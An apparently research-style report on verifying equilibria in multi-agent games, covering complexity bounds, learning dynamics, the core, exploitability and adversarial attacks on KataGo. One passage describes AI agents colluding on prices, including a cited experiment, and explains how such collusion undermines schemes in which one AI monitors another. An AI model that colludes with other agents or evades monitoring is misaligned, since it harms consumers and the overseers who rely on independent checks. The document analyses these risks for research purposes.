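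With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, rewards after round 44 add less than 0.01 to a scaled return. Computing a coordinated policy for a game with 100 states therefore requires solving about 4,400 small linear programs, one for the one-shot game at each state in each round. For Nash equilibria, each of these one-shot games may be PPAD-hard to solve. Turn-taking games are an exception, since in each state one agent picks its best action. The games in the 2022 proof are turn-taking, so even their Nash equilibria are easy to compute if policies may use the round number.

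Daskalakis and colleagues also gave a learning algorithm that finds time-varying coarse correlated equilibria when the transition probabilities are unknown. It needs polynomially many runs, whereas earlier methods either needed exponentially many in the number of agents or produced policies that depend on the whole history. The bound on the number of runs grows with the tenth power of the number of rounds, so it is mainly of theoretical value. In practice, a network also needs the round number as an input to follow a time-varying policy.

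### An equilibrium notion based on learning

D'Andrea and Light proposed another way to avoid the hardness results, the Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium. It is a distribution over stationary joint policies and states. Someone draws a joint policy, then draws a state according to how often that policy visits it. The agents see the state but not the policy. Each agent may follow the policy's action or commit in advance to a fixed action for this round, before play returns to the drawn policy. In equilibrium, no agent gains by committing to a fixed action in any state that occurs.

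In a game with one state, this is an ordinary coarse correlated equilibrium. If the distribution contains only one joint policy, the agents act independently under that policy, and every state occurs, then the policy is a stationary Nash equilibrium. D'Andrea and Light proved that two standard types of learning algorithm approach the set of these equilibria. The first type improves the policies by small gradient steps between separate runs, and it approaches the set in every finite discounted game. Its expected gap shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of runs, so a tenfold reduction may take 1,000 times as many runs. The second type learns from a single continuing run, and the proof requires that agents acting at random can get from any state to any other.

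The new set can be much larger than the set of stationary equilibria. In one example, two agents can each pay 1/2 to improve the chance of moving from a bad state to a good one. Paying benefits an agent exactly when the other pays with probability below 1/2. This game has three stationary Nash equilibria. In two of them, one agent always pays and the other never does. In the third, both pay with probability 1/2. The new notion also allows an even mixture of the two joint policies in which one agent pays with probability 2/3 and the other never pays. A property that holds in all three Nash equilibria can therefore fail for some member of the larger set.

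The definition covers only a change of action in a single round, so it does not rule out gains from a longer deviation. This matters less in large populations where each agent has only a small influence on the next state, as in a routing game with many drivers. D'Andrea and Light show that averaging the policies in such games gives an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of agents.

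### Potential games

Some games have enough shared structure for an approximate Nash equilibrium to be easy to find. In a Markov potential game there is a single function Φ of the joint policy, called the potential. Whenever one agent changes its policy, its return changes by exactly as much as Φ:

$$\Phi(\tilde\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) - \Phi(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) = V^i(\tilde\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) - V^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}).$$

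Here $\pi^i$ and $\tilde\pi^i$ are agent $i$'s old and new policies, $\pi^{-i}$ denotes the other agents' policies, and $V^i$ is agent $i$'s return. The simplest case is a team with a shared reward, where the potential is the team's return.

Agents can reach an approximate equilibrium by taking turns switching to a best response, with each agent switching only if it gains at least ε. Each switch raises the potential by at least ε. If the potential lies between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the process ends after at most 100 switches, and no agent can then gain 0.01 or more. Each switch requires solving one Markov decision process.

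The equilibrium it finds may be poor. If the sender and receiver share a discounted reward for delivering the data and both start idle, they are already in an equilibrium, so the process stops immediately. A planner that controls both agents could treat them as a single agent choosing joint actions and find the joint policy "always communicate". Garrido-Merchán warns that this shortcut is safe only for a central planner. If several joint actions are equally good, agents that choose separately may pick different ones.

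### From one equilibrium to all of them

Suppose two servers each choose an encrypted or an unencrypted protocol, with these payoffs:

| | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Unencrypted | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The servers are in equilibrium if both choose encryption or if neither does. In a third equilibrium, each server chooses encryption with probability 1/3 and earns 2/3 on average.

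The property to check is that both servers use encryption. If an algorithm returns the first equilibrium, the answer to E-Nash is yes, but A-Nash remains open. If it returns the second, the answer to A-Nash is no, but E-Nash remains open. Running the algorithm again from other starting points may find more equilibria, but it cannot show that there are no others.

Two-player zero-sum games are an exception for payoffs, because a player's expected return is the same in every equilibrium. The intruder's is 0.760, so one computation proves that it doesn't exceed 0.8 in any equilibrium.

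Finding an equilibrium with a given property is generally harder than finding an arbitrary one. Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player one-shot game has a Nash equilibrium with payoffs above a given level. Conitzer and Sandholm later gave a proof that covers many such properties. They translate a logical formula into a game that always has an equilibrium with low payoffs, and has one with higher payoffs exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Even an instant method for finding some equilibrium would not reveal whether the better one exists, because it could always return the one with low payoffs. One-shot games are Markov games with a single state, so these hardness results also apply to Markov games.

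In one-shot games, coarse correlated equilibria partly avoid this difficulty. A linear program can find the highest probability of a bad event over all of them, and this is also an upper bound for Nash equilibria, since every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated one. For the two servers, the program has four unknowns. Its solution is that they choose different protocols with probability at most 4/9 in any equilibrium, which is the probability in the third Nash equilibrium.

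The same method doesn't extend efficiently to stationary policies in Markov games, where finding even one coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard. But D'Andrea and Light's notion gives a linear program for any finite list of stationary joint policies. A verifier could use it to compute the worst case over all equilibria that mix policies from the list, though the result wouldn't cover policies outside the list.

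## What changes when threats must be credible or groups can deviate?

Nash equilibrium considers only deviations by one agent at a time, and under it a threat can deter an agent even if nobody would carry it out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats. The core, a notion from cooperative game theory, allows for joint deviations. Verifying the same system under different notions can produce opposite results, so a verifier has to know whether the agents can commit to carrying out threats or collude.

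### Empty threats

Suppose agent A divides ten units of bandwidth, and agent B sees the division before accepting or refusing it.

- A offers an even split.
  - B accepts: each gets 5.
  - B refuses: neither gets anything.
- A keeps nine units.
  - B accepts: A gets 9 and B gets 1.
  - B refuses: neither gets anything.

In one Nash equilibrium, B accepts only an even split, so A offers that. But B's threat to refuse is not credible, because if A kept nine units, B would do better to accept one unit than to refuse and get nothing.

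A joint policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those the policy never produces. Subgame perfection requires B to accept either offer, so A keeps nine units. The property "B gets at least 5" holds in some Nash equilibrium but in no subgame-perfect one.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium is stricter than Nash equilibrium but can be easier to check. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2025), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, study Markov games with a fixed number of rounds, in which each agent maximises its chance of reaching a target. In these games, deciding whether a given joint policy is a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, but deciding whether it is subgame-perfect is in PSPACE.

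To refute subgame perfection, the verifier needs to find one situation in which an agent could raise its chance of success by changing its action once. It can guess the situation and compare the chances of success with and without the change in polynomial memory. Such a situation doesn't refute a Nash equilibrium, because it may never arise. For that, the verifier must check whether an agent can raise its chance of success measured from the start of the game, which may require changing its actions in exponentially many situations.

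### A fixed leader among rational responders

A developer often knows its own agent's policy but only the goals of the other agents. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, call the known agent the leader. The verifier checks whether the leader's payoff exceeds a threshold in every rational response, meaning every equilibrium among the other agents while the leader's policy stays fixed. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) distinguishes this check from the harder task of finding a leader policy that passes it.

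Fixing one agent's policy can remove a bad equilibrium. If the receiver always communicates, the sender can ensure delivery with probability 1 by communicating too, so every rational response delivers the data. Requiring subgame perfection alone doesn't remove the bad equilibrium, because idling is still an equilibrium after every history.

Brice and colleagues build the leader's memory into the states of the game, so that the leader has no choices left, and then check all equilibria among the responders. The table gives the complexity for turn-based games without chance.

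| Objective | Nash responders | Subgame-perfect responders |
|---|---|---|
| Parity condition | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Reach a target as fast as possible | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Average reward | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Discounted reward | Decidability unknown | Decidability unknown |
| Energy: never let a resource run out | Undecidable | Undecidable |

In the coNP-complete cases, a "no" answer has a short proof, namely a rational response that leaves the leader at or below the threshold. The parity case avoids the doubly exponential complexity of LTL because the input gives the parity conditions directly. For energy objectives, the agents' resource levels can store the counters of a two-counter machine, and the problem is undecidable even with only two subgame-perfect responders.

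The result for discounted rewards matters most for reinforcement learning. Brice and colleagues show that an algorithm for this case could also decide, for a given discount factor, whether some infinite sequence of two given numbers has a discounted sum exactly equal to a given target. Brice listed the decidability of this problem as open in May 2026. The problem is easy for discount factors of at least 1/2, because a sequence can then reach every total between the smallest and the largest. Reinforcement learning normally uses discount factors well above 1/2, so the problem is weak evidence that typical cases are hard. For any discount factor, an algorithm can eventually confirm every "yes" to the verification question, but it may run forever when the answer is "no".

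With average rewards, some games have no subgame-perfect equilibrium. Brice and colleagues give an example in which the leader controls nothing and always receives 0. The claim that the leader gets more than 1 in every rational response would still pass verification, because there are no rational responses. They therefore propose finding the smallest tolerance ε for which an approximate subgame-perfect response exists, and checking all responses with that tolerance. The corrected problem is complete for the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with calls to a solver for NP problems.

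### Deviations by groups

The core deals with the idle equilibrium directly. In Gutierrez and colleagues' definition for Markov games, a group of agents has a beneficial deviation from a joint policy if

- no member's goal currently holds almost surely, and
- the group has policies that make every member's goal hold almost surely, whatever the other agents do.

The core is the set of joint policies from which no group has a beneficial deviation. E-Core is the problem of deciding whether a property holds almost surely under some joint policy in the core, and A-Core is the problem of deciding whether it holds almost surely under all of them.

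If the sender and receiver both idle, they can switch together to communicating in every round and both succeed almost surely, so the idle policy is not in the core. The same joint deviation is available whenever delivery is not almost sure. F delivered therefore holds throughout the core, and the answer to A-Core is yes, although the answer to A-Nash was no.

The algorithm for E-Core tries every set of agents as the winners. For each set, it checks two conditions:

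1. Some joint policy makes the property and every winner's goal hold almost surely, while no other agent's goal does.
2. No group of the remaining agents can guarantee all its members' goals against everyone else.

If both conditions hold for some set of winners, the answer to E-Core is yes. For A-Core, the algorithm instead looks for a member of the core in which the property fails with positive probability. There are only exponentially many sets and groups, but each check can take doubly exponential time because of the automata. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that E-Core and A-Core are 2EXPTIME-complete, like E-Nash and A-Nash. The lower bound again comes from games with a single agent.

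The upper bound comes from an algorithm that treats a group as one player, which in effect lets its members toss a shared coin in secret. The definition does not assume they can do this. Suppose two agents succeed once both choose the same bit as an opponent, but fail forever if they choose different bits from each other. With a secret shared coin, they match the opponent half the time, so they succeed almost surely. If they randomise separately, they risk choosing different bits, and if they don't randomise, the opponent can always choose the other bit. The algorithm is correct for agents with shared secret randomness, such as copies of a program with the same random seed. For other agents, it can wrongly exclude joint policies from the core, so the upper bound needs a further argument.

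Chance makes it harder to check a single proposed deviation. Once the group's policies are fixed, the remaining agents act as one player trying to make some member fail. As with membership, this check is in PSPACE without chance but 2EXPTIME-complete with it.

### When the core is empty, and when it is too large

In *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023) prove that the core is never empty in games without chance if the agents have LTL goals. The proof starts from any joint policy and, if some group has a beneficial deviation, lets that group deviate. Its members now succeed whatever the others do, so they never join a later deviation and no later deviation can harm them. With ten agents, this process ends after at most ten deviations. The 2021 paper on Markov games notes that the argument also works with chance. A "yes" to A-Core is therefore never true merely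 because the core is empty, whereas a "yes" to A-Nash can be true merely because no Nash equilibrium exists.

For a system without chance, checking the core also gives the same answers on equivalent descriptions of the system. Two descriptions are equivalent, or bisimilar, if each can match every step of the other and the same basic facts hold in matching states. A verifier can therefore merge equivalent states before checking the core. But merging them can change the answers for Nash equilibria, because policies depend on past states, and duplicate states may reveal who deviated.

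With average rewards, the core can be empty. In an example by Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, three agents choose among outcomes with these payoffs:

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Yellow | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Agents 2 and 3 can together force blue, which both prefer to red. Agents 1 and 3 can force yellow instead of blue, and agents 1 and 2 can force red instead of yellow. If the agents don't agree on an outcome, each gets −1, so all three would rather deviate together. Therefore, no joint policy is stable. With one or two agents, however, the core of an average-reward game is never empty.

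The core can also contain joint policies that are not Nash equilibria, because a deviation rules out a joint policy only if it succeeds however the other agents react. In another of their examples, agent 1 succeeds and agent 2 fails. Agent 2 could succeed by changing its action alone, but agent 1 could block this by changing its own action. The joint policy is therefore in the core, even though agent 1 would gain nothing by blocking.

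The "strong core" therefore counts a reaction only if everyone who succeeded before the deviation still succeeds. This removes the outcome in the example, but the strong core can be empty with four or more agents. The best known algorithm for checking a property of the strong core takes triply exponential time.

Another limitation of the core is that satisfied agents never join a deviation. Suppose agent 1 is always satisfied and can choose whether agent 2 or agent 3 succeeds. If it chooses agent 2, the outcome is in the core, even though agents 1 and 3 could together guarantee both their goals. An AI agent might well help another copy of itself when its own goal is met either way, but this definition doesn't count that as a deviation.

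The core also doesn't cover groups that deviate only to cause harm. Brice proposes strong secure equilibria for protocols between agents that don't trust one another. In a strong secure equilibrium, no group can harm another agent without also harming one of its own members. Deciding whether such an equilibrium meets given payoff limits is PSPACE-complete for parity games without chance.

### Which notion fits AI agents?

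Allowing joint deviations helps a designer who wants agents to cooperate, but not one who wants them to compete. Suppose two sellers each choose a price once, with these profits:

| | High price | Low price |
|---|---|---|
| High price | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Low price | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both sellers to charge the low price, and it is also subgame-perfect. It is not in the core, because the sellers can agree to raise their prices together. If both charge the high price, neither can guarantee itself more than 3, since the other could cut its price. If only one charges the low price, the other can guarantee itself at least 1 by cutting its price too. When sellers don't randomise, the core therefore consists only of price-fixing, with both charging the high price. The property "both prices are low" holds in every Nash equilibrium but fails throughout the core.

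The relevant answer depends on whether the sellers can make a binding agreement. Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues assume that an unspecified mechanism outside the game enforces such agreements. For human firms, it might be a contract. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that AI agents may be better than humans at committing and colluding, because they can share some of their code or reasoning. For example, each seller's program could charge the high price only if the other seller's program is identical. If both sellers use this program, neither gains by switching to a different one, so they can fix prices without a contract.

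The same ability undermines subgame perfection. In the bandwidth game, B's threat to refuse an unequal split is empty only because B can reconsider. If A can read B's code and B cannot change it, the threat is credible and A offers an even split. A verifier based on subgame perfection would wrongly predict that B gets only one unit. AISI therefore warns that subgame perfection may be too narrow for AI agents and lists the correct solution concept as an open problem.

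Reading agent B's code does not always establish a commitment, because agent A must also know that B is running that code and that B's owner won't replace it. If B's policy is a neural network, A has to work out what the network would do in situations that have not arisen, which is itself a hard verification problem. Subgame perfection remains a reasonable assumption for agents that cannot inspect one another and can revise their plans at any time. The leader model suits a developer that can guarantee its own agent's policy but does not know whether the other agents can commit.

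The core is more relevant if agents share an owner, a communication channel or a base model. The price-fixing in Anthropic's market experiment shows that at least some current agents look for joint deviations. AISI points out that AI systems may collude in ways humans would not expect, which makes collusion harder to detect. Collusion matters for safety proposals in which one AI monitors another, because they assume the two are independent. AISI asks for a precise definition of the independence these proposals need.

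## Do learning agents reach the equilibria that are being checked?

Learning agents often fail to reach an equilibrium, and a property that holds in every equilibrium may then fail for them. Even in very simple games, their policies can cycle forever, and no algorithm can predict in general where an idealised learning process will go. Researchers have proved convergence mostly for the average of the agents' policies over training, or for agents that share a goal. A developer can test how far a trained joint policy is from equilibrium by searching for a profitable deviation, but failing to find one does little to show that none exists.

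### Each agent's environment keeps changing

An agent learning in a fixed environment can keep relying on its old data, but in a Markov game those data go out of date as other agents change their policies. Suppose the receiver communicates in 90 per cent of rounds and the loss rate is 0.1. A block then arrives with probability 0.81 whenever the sender communicates. If the receiver later communicates in only 10 per cent of rounds, that probability drops to 0.09, so the sender's earlier estimate is nine times too high although the network has not changed. The receiver may have changed its policy in response to the sender's learning.

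Researchers call this non-stationarity. In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) write the transition probabilities that agent $i$ faces in episode $t$ as

$$P^i_t(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} \pi^{-i}_t(a^{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a^i, a^{-i}),$$

where $\pi^{-i}_t$, the other agents' joint policy in that episode, is the only part that changes during training.

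When a partner reacts to the learner, trying an action even once can permanently lower the learner's reward. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) describes a repeated game in which a learner chooses between two actions. One type of partner gives the learner a reward of 2 per round for the first action, but if the learner ever tries the second, the partner switches permanently to a safe action that gives the learner 1. Another type does the same with the two actions swapped. A learner that isn't told which type it faces can do no better than choose by coin toss and stick with the choice, which yields an average of 1.5 per round, compared with 2 for a learner that is told.

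Their main theorem assumes that if the learner commits to one action forever, its long-run average payoff doesn't depend on what happened before. This excludes partners that punish past actions forever. Even so, in some games no learning algorithm does as well as the best fixed action against every such partner. The partner can keep increasing the time it takes to settle, so the learner never knows whether it has tested an action for long enough. In the proof, the partner is tailored to the learner's algorithm, so typical partners may be easier to learn against. But some ordinary learning rules also adjust slowly. For example, a partner that responds to the learner's average past behaviour may need more than 1,000 rounds of a new action to outweigh 1,000 rounds of the old one.

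### Policies that cycle

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2.

Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which the first and second player choose heads. Under replicator dynamics, a standard model of learning in continuous time, the probability of an action grows in proportion to how much better than average it does:

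$$\dot x = 2x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \dot y = -2y(1-y)(2x-1).$$

Differentiating shows that the product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ never changes. At the equilibrium, the product is 0.0625. If the players start at $x = 0.8$ and $y = 0.5$, it is 0.04, so they never reach the equilibrium. Each player's probability of heads swings between 0.2 and 0.8 forever.

Over a full cycle, however, both probabilities average exactly 1/2, so the average policies have converged to the equilibrium even though the current policies have not. Whenever $x = 0.8$, for example, the second player could win 0.6 per round by always choosing tails.

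Real learning algorithms update in discrete steps, which makes learning less stable in this game. Multiplicative weights, the discrete counterpart of replicator dynamics, multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta u}$, where $u$ is the action's payoff and $\eta$ the step size, and then rescales the probabilities. With $\eta = 0.5$, one update from the same starting point lowers the product from 0.040 to 0.037. Every further update lowers it again, so the policies spiral away from the equilibrium.

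This matters for verification because developers usually deploy the policies from the end of training, which may lie anywhere on the cycle. Deploying an average of the training policies instead can require the agents to coordinate. Suppose two robots keep left during the first half of training and keep right during the second half. They never collide in training. If each robot independently picks one of its past policies at random, they pick conflicting ones half the time.

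Other learning rules avoid cycling in some games. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) lists convergence results for potential games, two-player zero-sum games, and two-player games in which one player has only two actions. But after more than seventy years of research, nobody has found a rule that converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game and takes only polynomial time per step.

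A 2023 theorem offers a limited explanation for this failure. It gives a game in which no rule converges, but Biggar and colleagues point out that it requires a very strong form of convergence and that the game's payoffs contain numerical coincidences. Under a weaker definition, one rule does converge: choose an equilibrium in advance and move straight towards it. Its first step requires finding an equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard. They conjecture that every rule that converges in all games has steps that are similarly hard to compute, so that a rule whose steps could each be computed in polynomial time would imply P = PPAD, even if it were allowed exponentially many steps.

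### Learning processes that can run any program

In some games, learning can be as hard to predict as an arbitrary computer program. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, proved this for replicator dynamics in a matrix game, which has a single state and no chance. Two players have the same payoff matrix $A$ and start with the same policy $x$, so their policies stay equal and follow

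$$\dot x_i = x_i\bigl((Ax)_i - x^{\mathsf T} A x\bigr).$$

The proof has three steps.

1. It starts from equations that Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas had constructed in 2021. These are polynomials of degree 58 that move a point around a sphere in 18-dimensional space and simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The starting point encodes the program and its input. The moving point enters a certain region exactly when the program halts with a certain output.
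2. Andrade and colleagues add the term $x_i(1 - \lVert x \rVert^2)$ to each equation. The term is zero on the sphere and pulls nearby points towards it. They then shift the whole system so that all coordinates stay positive.
3. They treat each product of variables, such as $x_1^2 x_2$, as a variable of its own. Its growth rate is twice that of $x_1$ plus that of $x_2$, and these rates are themselves weighted sums of such products. After rescaling so that the new variables sum to one, the result is a replicator equation with one action per product and one extra.

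Therefore, for some fixed game, no algorithm can decide, given a starting policy and a target region, whether learning ever enters the region. The two-counter proof also used a game to simulate a computer, but there the agents' equilibrium behaviour carried out the computation, whereas here the learning process does.

Andrade and colleagues conclude that it is also undecidable whether learning converges to an equilibrium, since this is a special case of whether it reaches a region. This conclusion doesn't follow, because a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable. The regions in their proof mark the end of a computation and need not contain an equilibrium.

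The theorem also depends on exact real numbers. A Turing machine's memory can have infinitely many different contents, and the proof represents each by a policy. All policies lie in a bounded space, so some of them must be arbitrarily close together. Random noise of any fixed size would make these policies indistinguishable, and the simulation would fail. The theorem doesn't cover agents that learn from sampled rewards, because they always face such noise.

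On a real computer without randomness, the problem becomes decidable. A learning process that stores six 64-bit probabilities has at most $2^{384}$, or about $4 \times 10^{115}$, states, so a verifier could in principle run it until a state repeats, although this might take far too long to be useful.

A weaker result holds in discrete time. For any number $k$, multiplicative weights with a small enough step size can simulate every computation that settles within $k$ steps. The error bound grows exponentially with the number of updates, so the proof gives no single step size that works for all computations. Andrade and colleagues left open whether discrete learning can simulate every program.

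The size of the game also limits the theorem. Their bound on the number of actions is $\binom{76}{18} + 1$, or about $1.25 \times 10^{17}$, though they expect that far fewer would be enough. A game with two players and two actions each is described by only two probabilities, $x$ and $y$. Biggar and colleagues note that a continuous system with two dimensions can only settle or cycle, so it cannot run arbitrary programs. Continuous systems with three or more dimensions can be chaotic, and so can even very small games with discrete updates. The theorem therefore rules out a general method for predicting idealised learners, but a verifier may still be able to analyse a particular learning rule in a particular game.

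### What independent learners can guarantee

In September 2026, Yorulmaz and colleagues proved a convergence result for every finite discounted Markov game. Each agent learns only from its own feedback, without communication or shared randomness, and the agents' average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This holds even if a deviating agent may use a policy that depends on the full history.

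The algorithm reduces non-stationarity by having agents make smaller policy updates for early rounds than for late ones. A change of policy in round 1 affects which states the agents reach in all later rounds, so small early updates give the agents time to adapt their later policies.

However, the guaranteed rate of convergence is slow. For games of $H$ rounds, the largest possible gain from opting out shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$ after $T$ episodes. With ten rounds, a tenfold reduction can require about 22 billion times as many episodes. For discounted games, the algorithm ignores rounds too distant to matter much. With a discount factor of 0.9, total costs between 0 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, it must handle 51 rounds. For two agents with two actions each, the bound then exceeds $10^{400}$ episodes. In experiments with four small games, the possible gain fell substantially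 within 1,000 episodes, so the bound is probably very pessimistic for many games.

For a fixed discount factor, the bound is quasi-polynomial in the required accuracy. Yorulmaz and colleagues show that, if PPAD-ETH is true, no algorithm that outputs a list of polynomially many joint policies can run in polynomial time for every polynomially small tolerance.

The guarantee has three main assumptions:

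- Every agent runs this algorithm.
- After each episode, each agent learns the exact value of each of its actions in every state, given the others' current policies. A second version needs only the agent's own observations and costs, but assumes that exploring agents reach every state with at least some minimum probability.
- The equilibrium is a mixture of all the joint policies used during training. The final joint policy may be far from equilibrium.

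D'Andrea and Light's equilibrium notion, which also describes mixtures of policies, covers more common learning algorithms. Their guarantee requires low regret in each state and accurate evaluation of the current joint policy. They also prove a converse, that for every equilibrium of this kind, some learning algorithm meets both conditions and approaches it. So if a property fails in one of these equilibria, a verifier cannot rule out the failure without more information about the learning algorithm than these two conditions.

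### ALMANAC: learning to satisfy LTL formulas

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate and colleagues, 2021) introduced ALMANAC, a learning algorithm for agents with LTL goals. The agents don't need to know the transition probabilities. They jointly maximise a weighted sum of the probabilities of satisfying several formulas, so they act as a team even if the formulas conflict.

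ALMANAC translates each formula into an automaton, and a run satisfies the formula if it visits the automaton's accepting states infinitely often. The agents see the automaton's current state, which gives them the memory they need, and receive a reward of 1 at each visit to an accepting state. ALMANAC applies the discount factor $\gamma$ only when a reward arrives, so a run that satisfies the formula earns $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, however long the rewards take to arrive.

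This removes the sender and receiver's incentive to risk the fast link, which fails 5 per cent of the time. Under ALMANAC's rewards, the ordinary link is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the fast link $0.95/(1-\gamma)$, so the agents prefer the ordinary link for every $\gamma$. In other games, $\gamma$ may have to be close enough to 1, and the agents don't know in advance how close. ALMANAC also learns a second value with ordinary discounting, which it uses to choose the faster of two policies that satisfy the formulas equally well.

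Learning is harder when waiting is not discounted. If the agents go round a loop without rewards, an incorrect estimate of the loop's value can persist, because each state's estimate is copied from the next. ALMANAC therefore updates the earlier states only after a reward arrives or it reaches a state with an estimated value of zero.

Hammond and colleagues prove that the joint policy converges, up to an error that depends on how well the networks can represent the required updates. If each agent stores only its own policy, the joint policy converges to a local optimum, where no agent can improve the weighted sum by changing only its own policy. To guarantee the global optimum, every agent must store the entire joint policy and use the same random seed, which in effect makes them one agent.

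The proof assumes that, under every joint policy, the combined system of game and automata can get from any state to any other. A finite Markov chain with this property visits every state infinitely often, including the accepting ones. Read literally, the assumption therefore means that every joint policy satisfies every formula almost surely, which leaves nothing to learn. The assumption makes more sense for the training process, which restarts at random, but the proof would then have to account for the restarts.

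The guarantee also sets no limit on training time. Hammond and colleagues trained teams of one to five agents for 5,000 episodes in random games and compared the results with the optimum computed by PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. In the games that PRISM could solve, which had up to 512 states, the weighted satisfaction probability differed from the optimum by about 0.21 on average. A developer would therefore still need to model-check the trained policies.

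### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

If a developer cannot prove that training reached an equilibrium, they can freeze the trained policies and measure their exploitability, the most that any single agent could gain by changing its policy. Freezing the policies removes the non-stationarity. In a small game with known probabilities, a verifier can then compute the best responses exactly.

In a large game, the usual method is to train a new agent against the frozen ones and record how much it gains. This gain is a lower bound on exploitability, so a large gain shows that the joint policy is far from equilibrium. If the new agent gains nothing, the joint policy may be close to equilibrium, or training may have missed a profitable deviation.

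The best-known example comes from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which had learned by self-play. They trained their adversary only against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights.

Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against a version of KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. If two players take each colour equally often, an equilibrium policy loses at most half its games, so the version that lost more than 97 per cent has an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points.

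The adversary won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger KataGo failed to recognise. The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. A high rating against ordinary opponents is therefore poor evidence that a policy is close to equilibrium.

### What later defences achieved

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. For the first, KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to the program's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. For the third, they built a Go program with a different network architecture, a vision transformer.

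| Defence | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, a different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against attacks that the programs had already seen. The version with added positions never lost to the original adversary, and the version trained for nine rounds lost only a few per cent of games to earlier ones. But most of the new adversaries found variants of the same ring attack, which people could easily recognise and avoid. The 91 per cent result came from a new tactic, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.

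The nine-round version also shows that a failed attack can be misleading. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games against it when it searched 512 positions per move won only 4 per cent at 4,096. A tester with only that adversary might have concluded that more search had solved the problem, but the other adversary still won 42 per cent at 65,536.

### Close to equilibrium but unsafe

Even an accurate measurement of low exploitability may not establish a safety property. Suppose two delivery robots meet at a narrow crossing in one delivery out of 1,000. Each can brake or drive on. If both drive on, they crash and each loses 1 unit of reward. Nothing else at the crossing, including braking, affects their rewards.

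In every exact Nash equilibrium, the probability of a crash is zero. If it were positive, either robot could gain by always braking. If both robots always drive on, they crash whenever they meet, but a robot that switched to braking would save only $1 \times 0.001 = 0.001$ per delivery on average. This joint policy is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.001. Someone who proved "no crash" for all exact equilibria, and then measured an exploitability of 0.001, might wrongly conclude that the robots were safe.

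The developer can fix this by relating the tolerance to the cost of a crash. If a crash costs each robot $C$ and happens with probability $c$ per delivery, a robot that always brakes gains $cC$. In an ε-equilibrium this gain is at most ε, so

$$c \le \frac{\varepsilon}{C}.$$

With ε = 0.001 and $C = 1$, the guarantee allows one crash per 1,000 deliveries. Raising $C$ to 1,000 with the same ε reduces this to one crash per million deliveries. The argument works because the rewards penalise crashes and either robot can prevent a crash on its own. It also requires an upper bound on exploitability, whereas training an adversary, as in the Go experiments, gives only a lower bound.

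## How far do equilibrium-checking tools scale, and do worst-case limits matter in practice?

Current tools can check equilibria only in small games. In published benchmarks, EVE handled up to eight agents and a few hundred states, and PRISM-games handled up to five agents and 1.8 million states. The formulas in these tests were mostly short, so the doubly exponential worst case had little effect. Running time grew mainly with the number of agents and actions. Exploiting symmetry and merging equivalent states could make it possible to check larger games, but both can change which equilibria a verifier finds.

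### EVE

EVE takes a game without chance, an LTL goal for each agent and an LTL property to check. The user describes each agent by the on-off variables it controls and by rules for how it may set them when a given condition holds. When several rules apply, the agent can choose between them. EVE reduces the question to parity games and returns yes or no. If it finds a suitable equilibrium, it can also construct a policy for each agent, and together these policies form a counterexample when the answer to A-Nash is no.

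In *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, Gutierrez and colleagues tested EVE on servers that hold copies of the same data. Each server either serves clients or "gossips", exchanging updates with another gossiping server, and its goal is to gossip infinitely often. The table shows how many seconds EVE and two other tools took to answer an E-Nash question, with a time limit of two hours.

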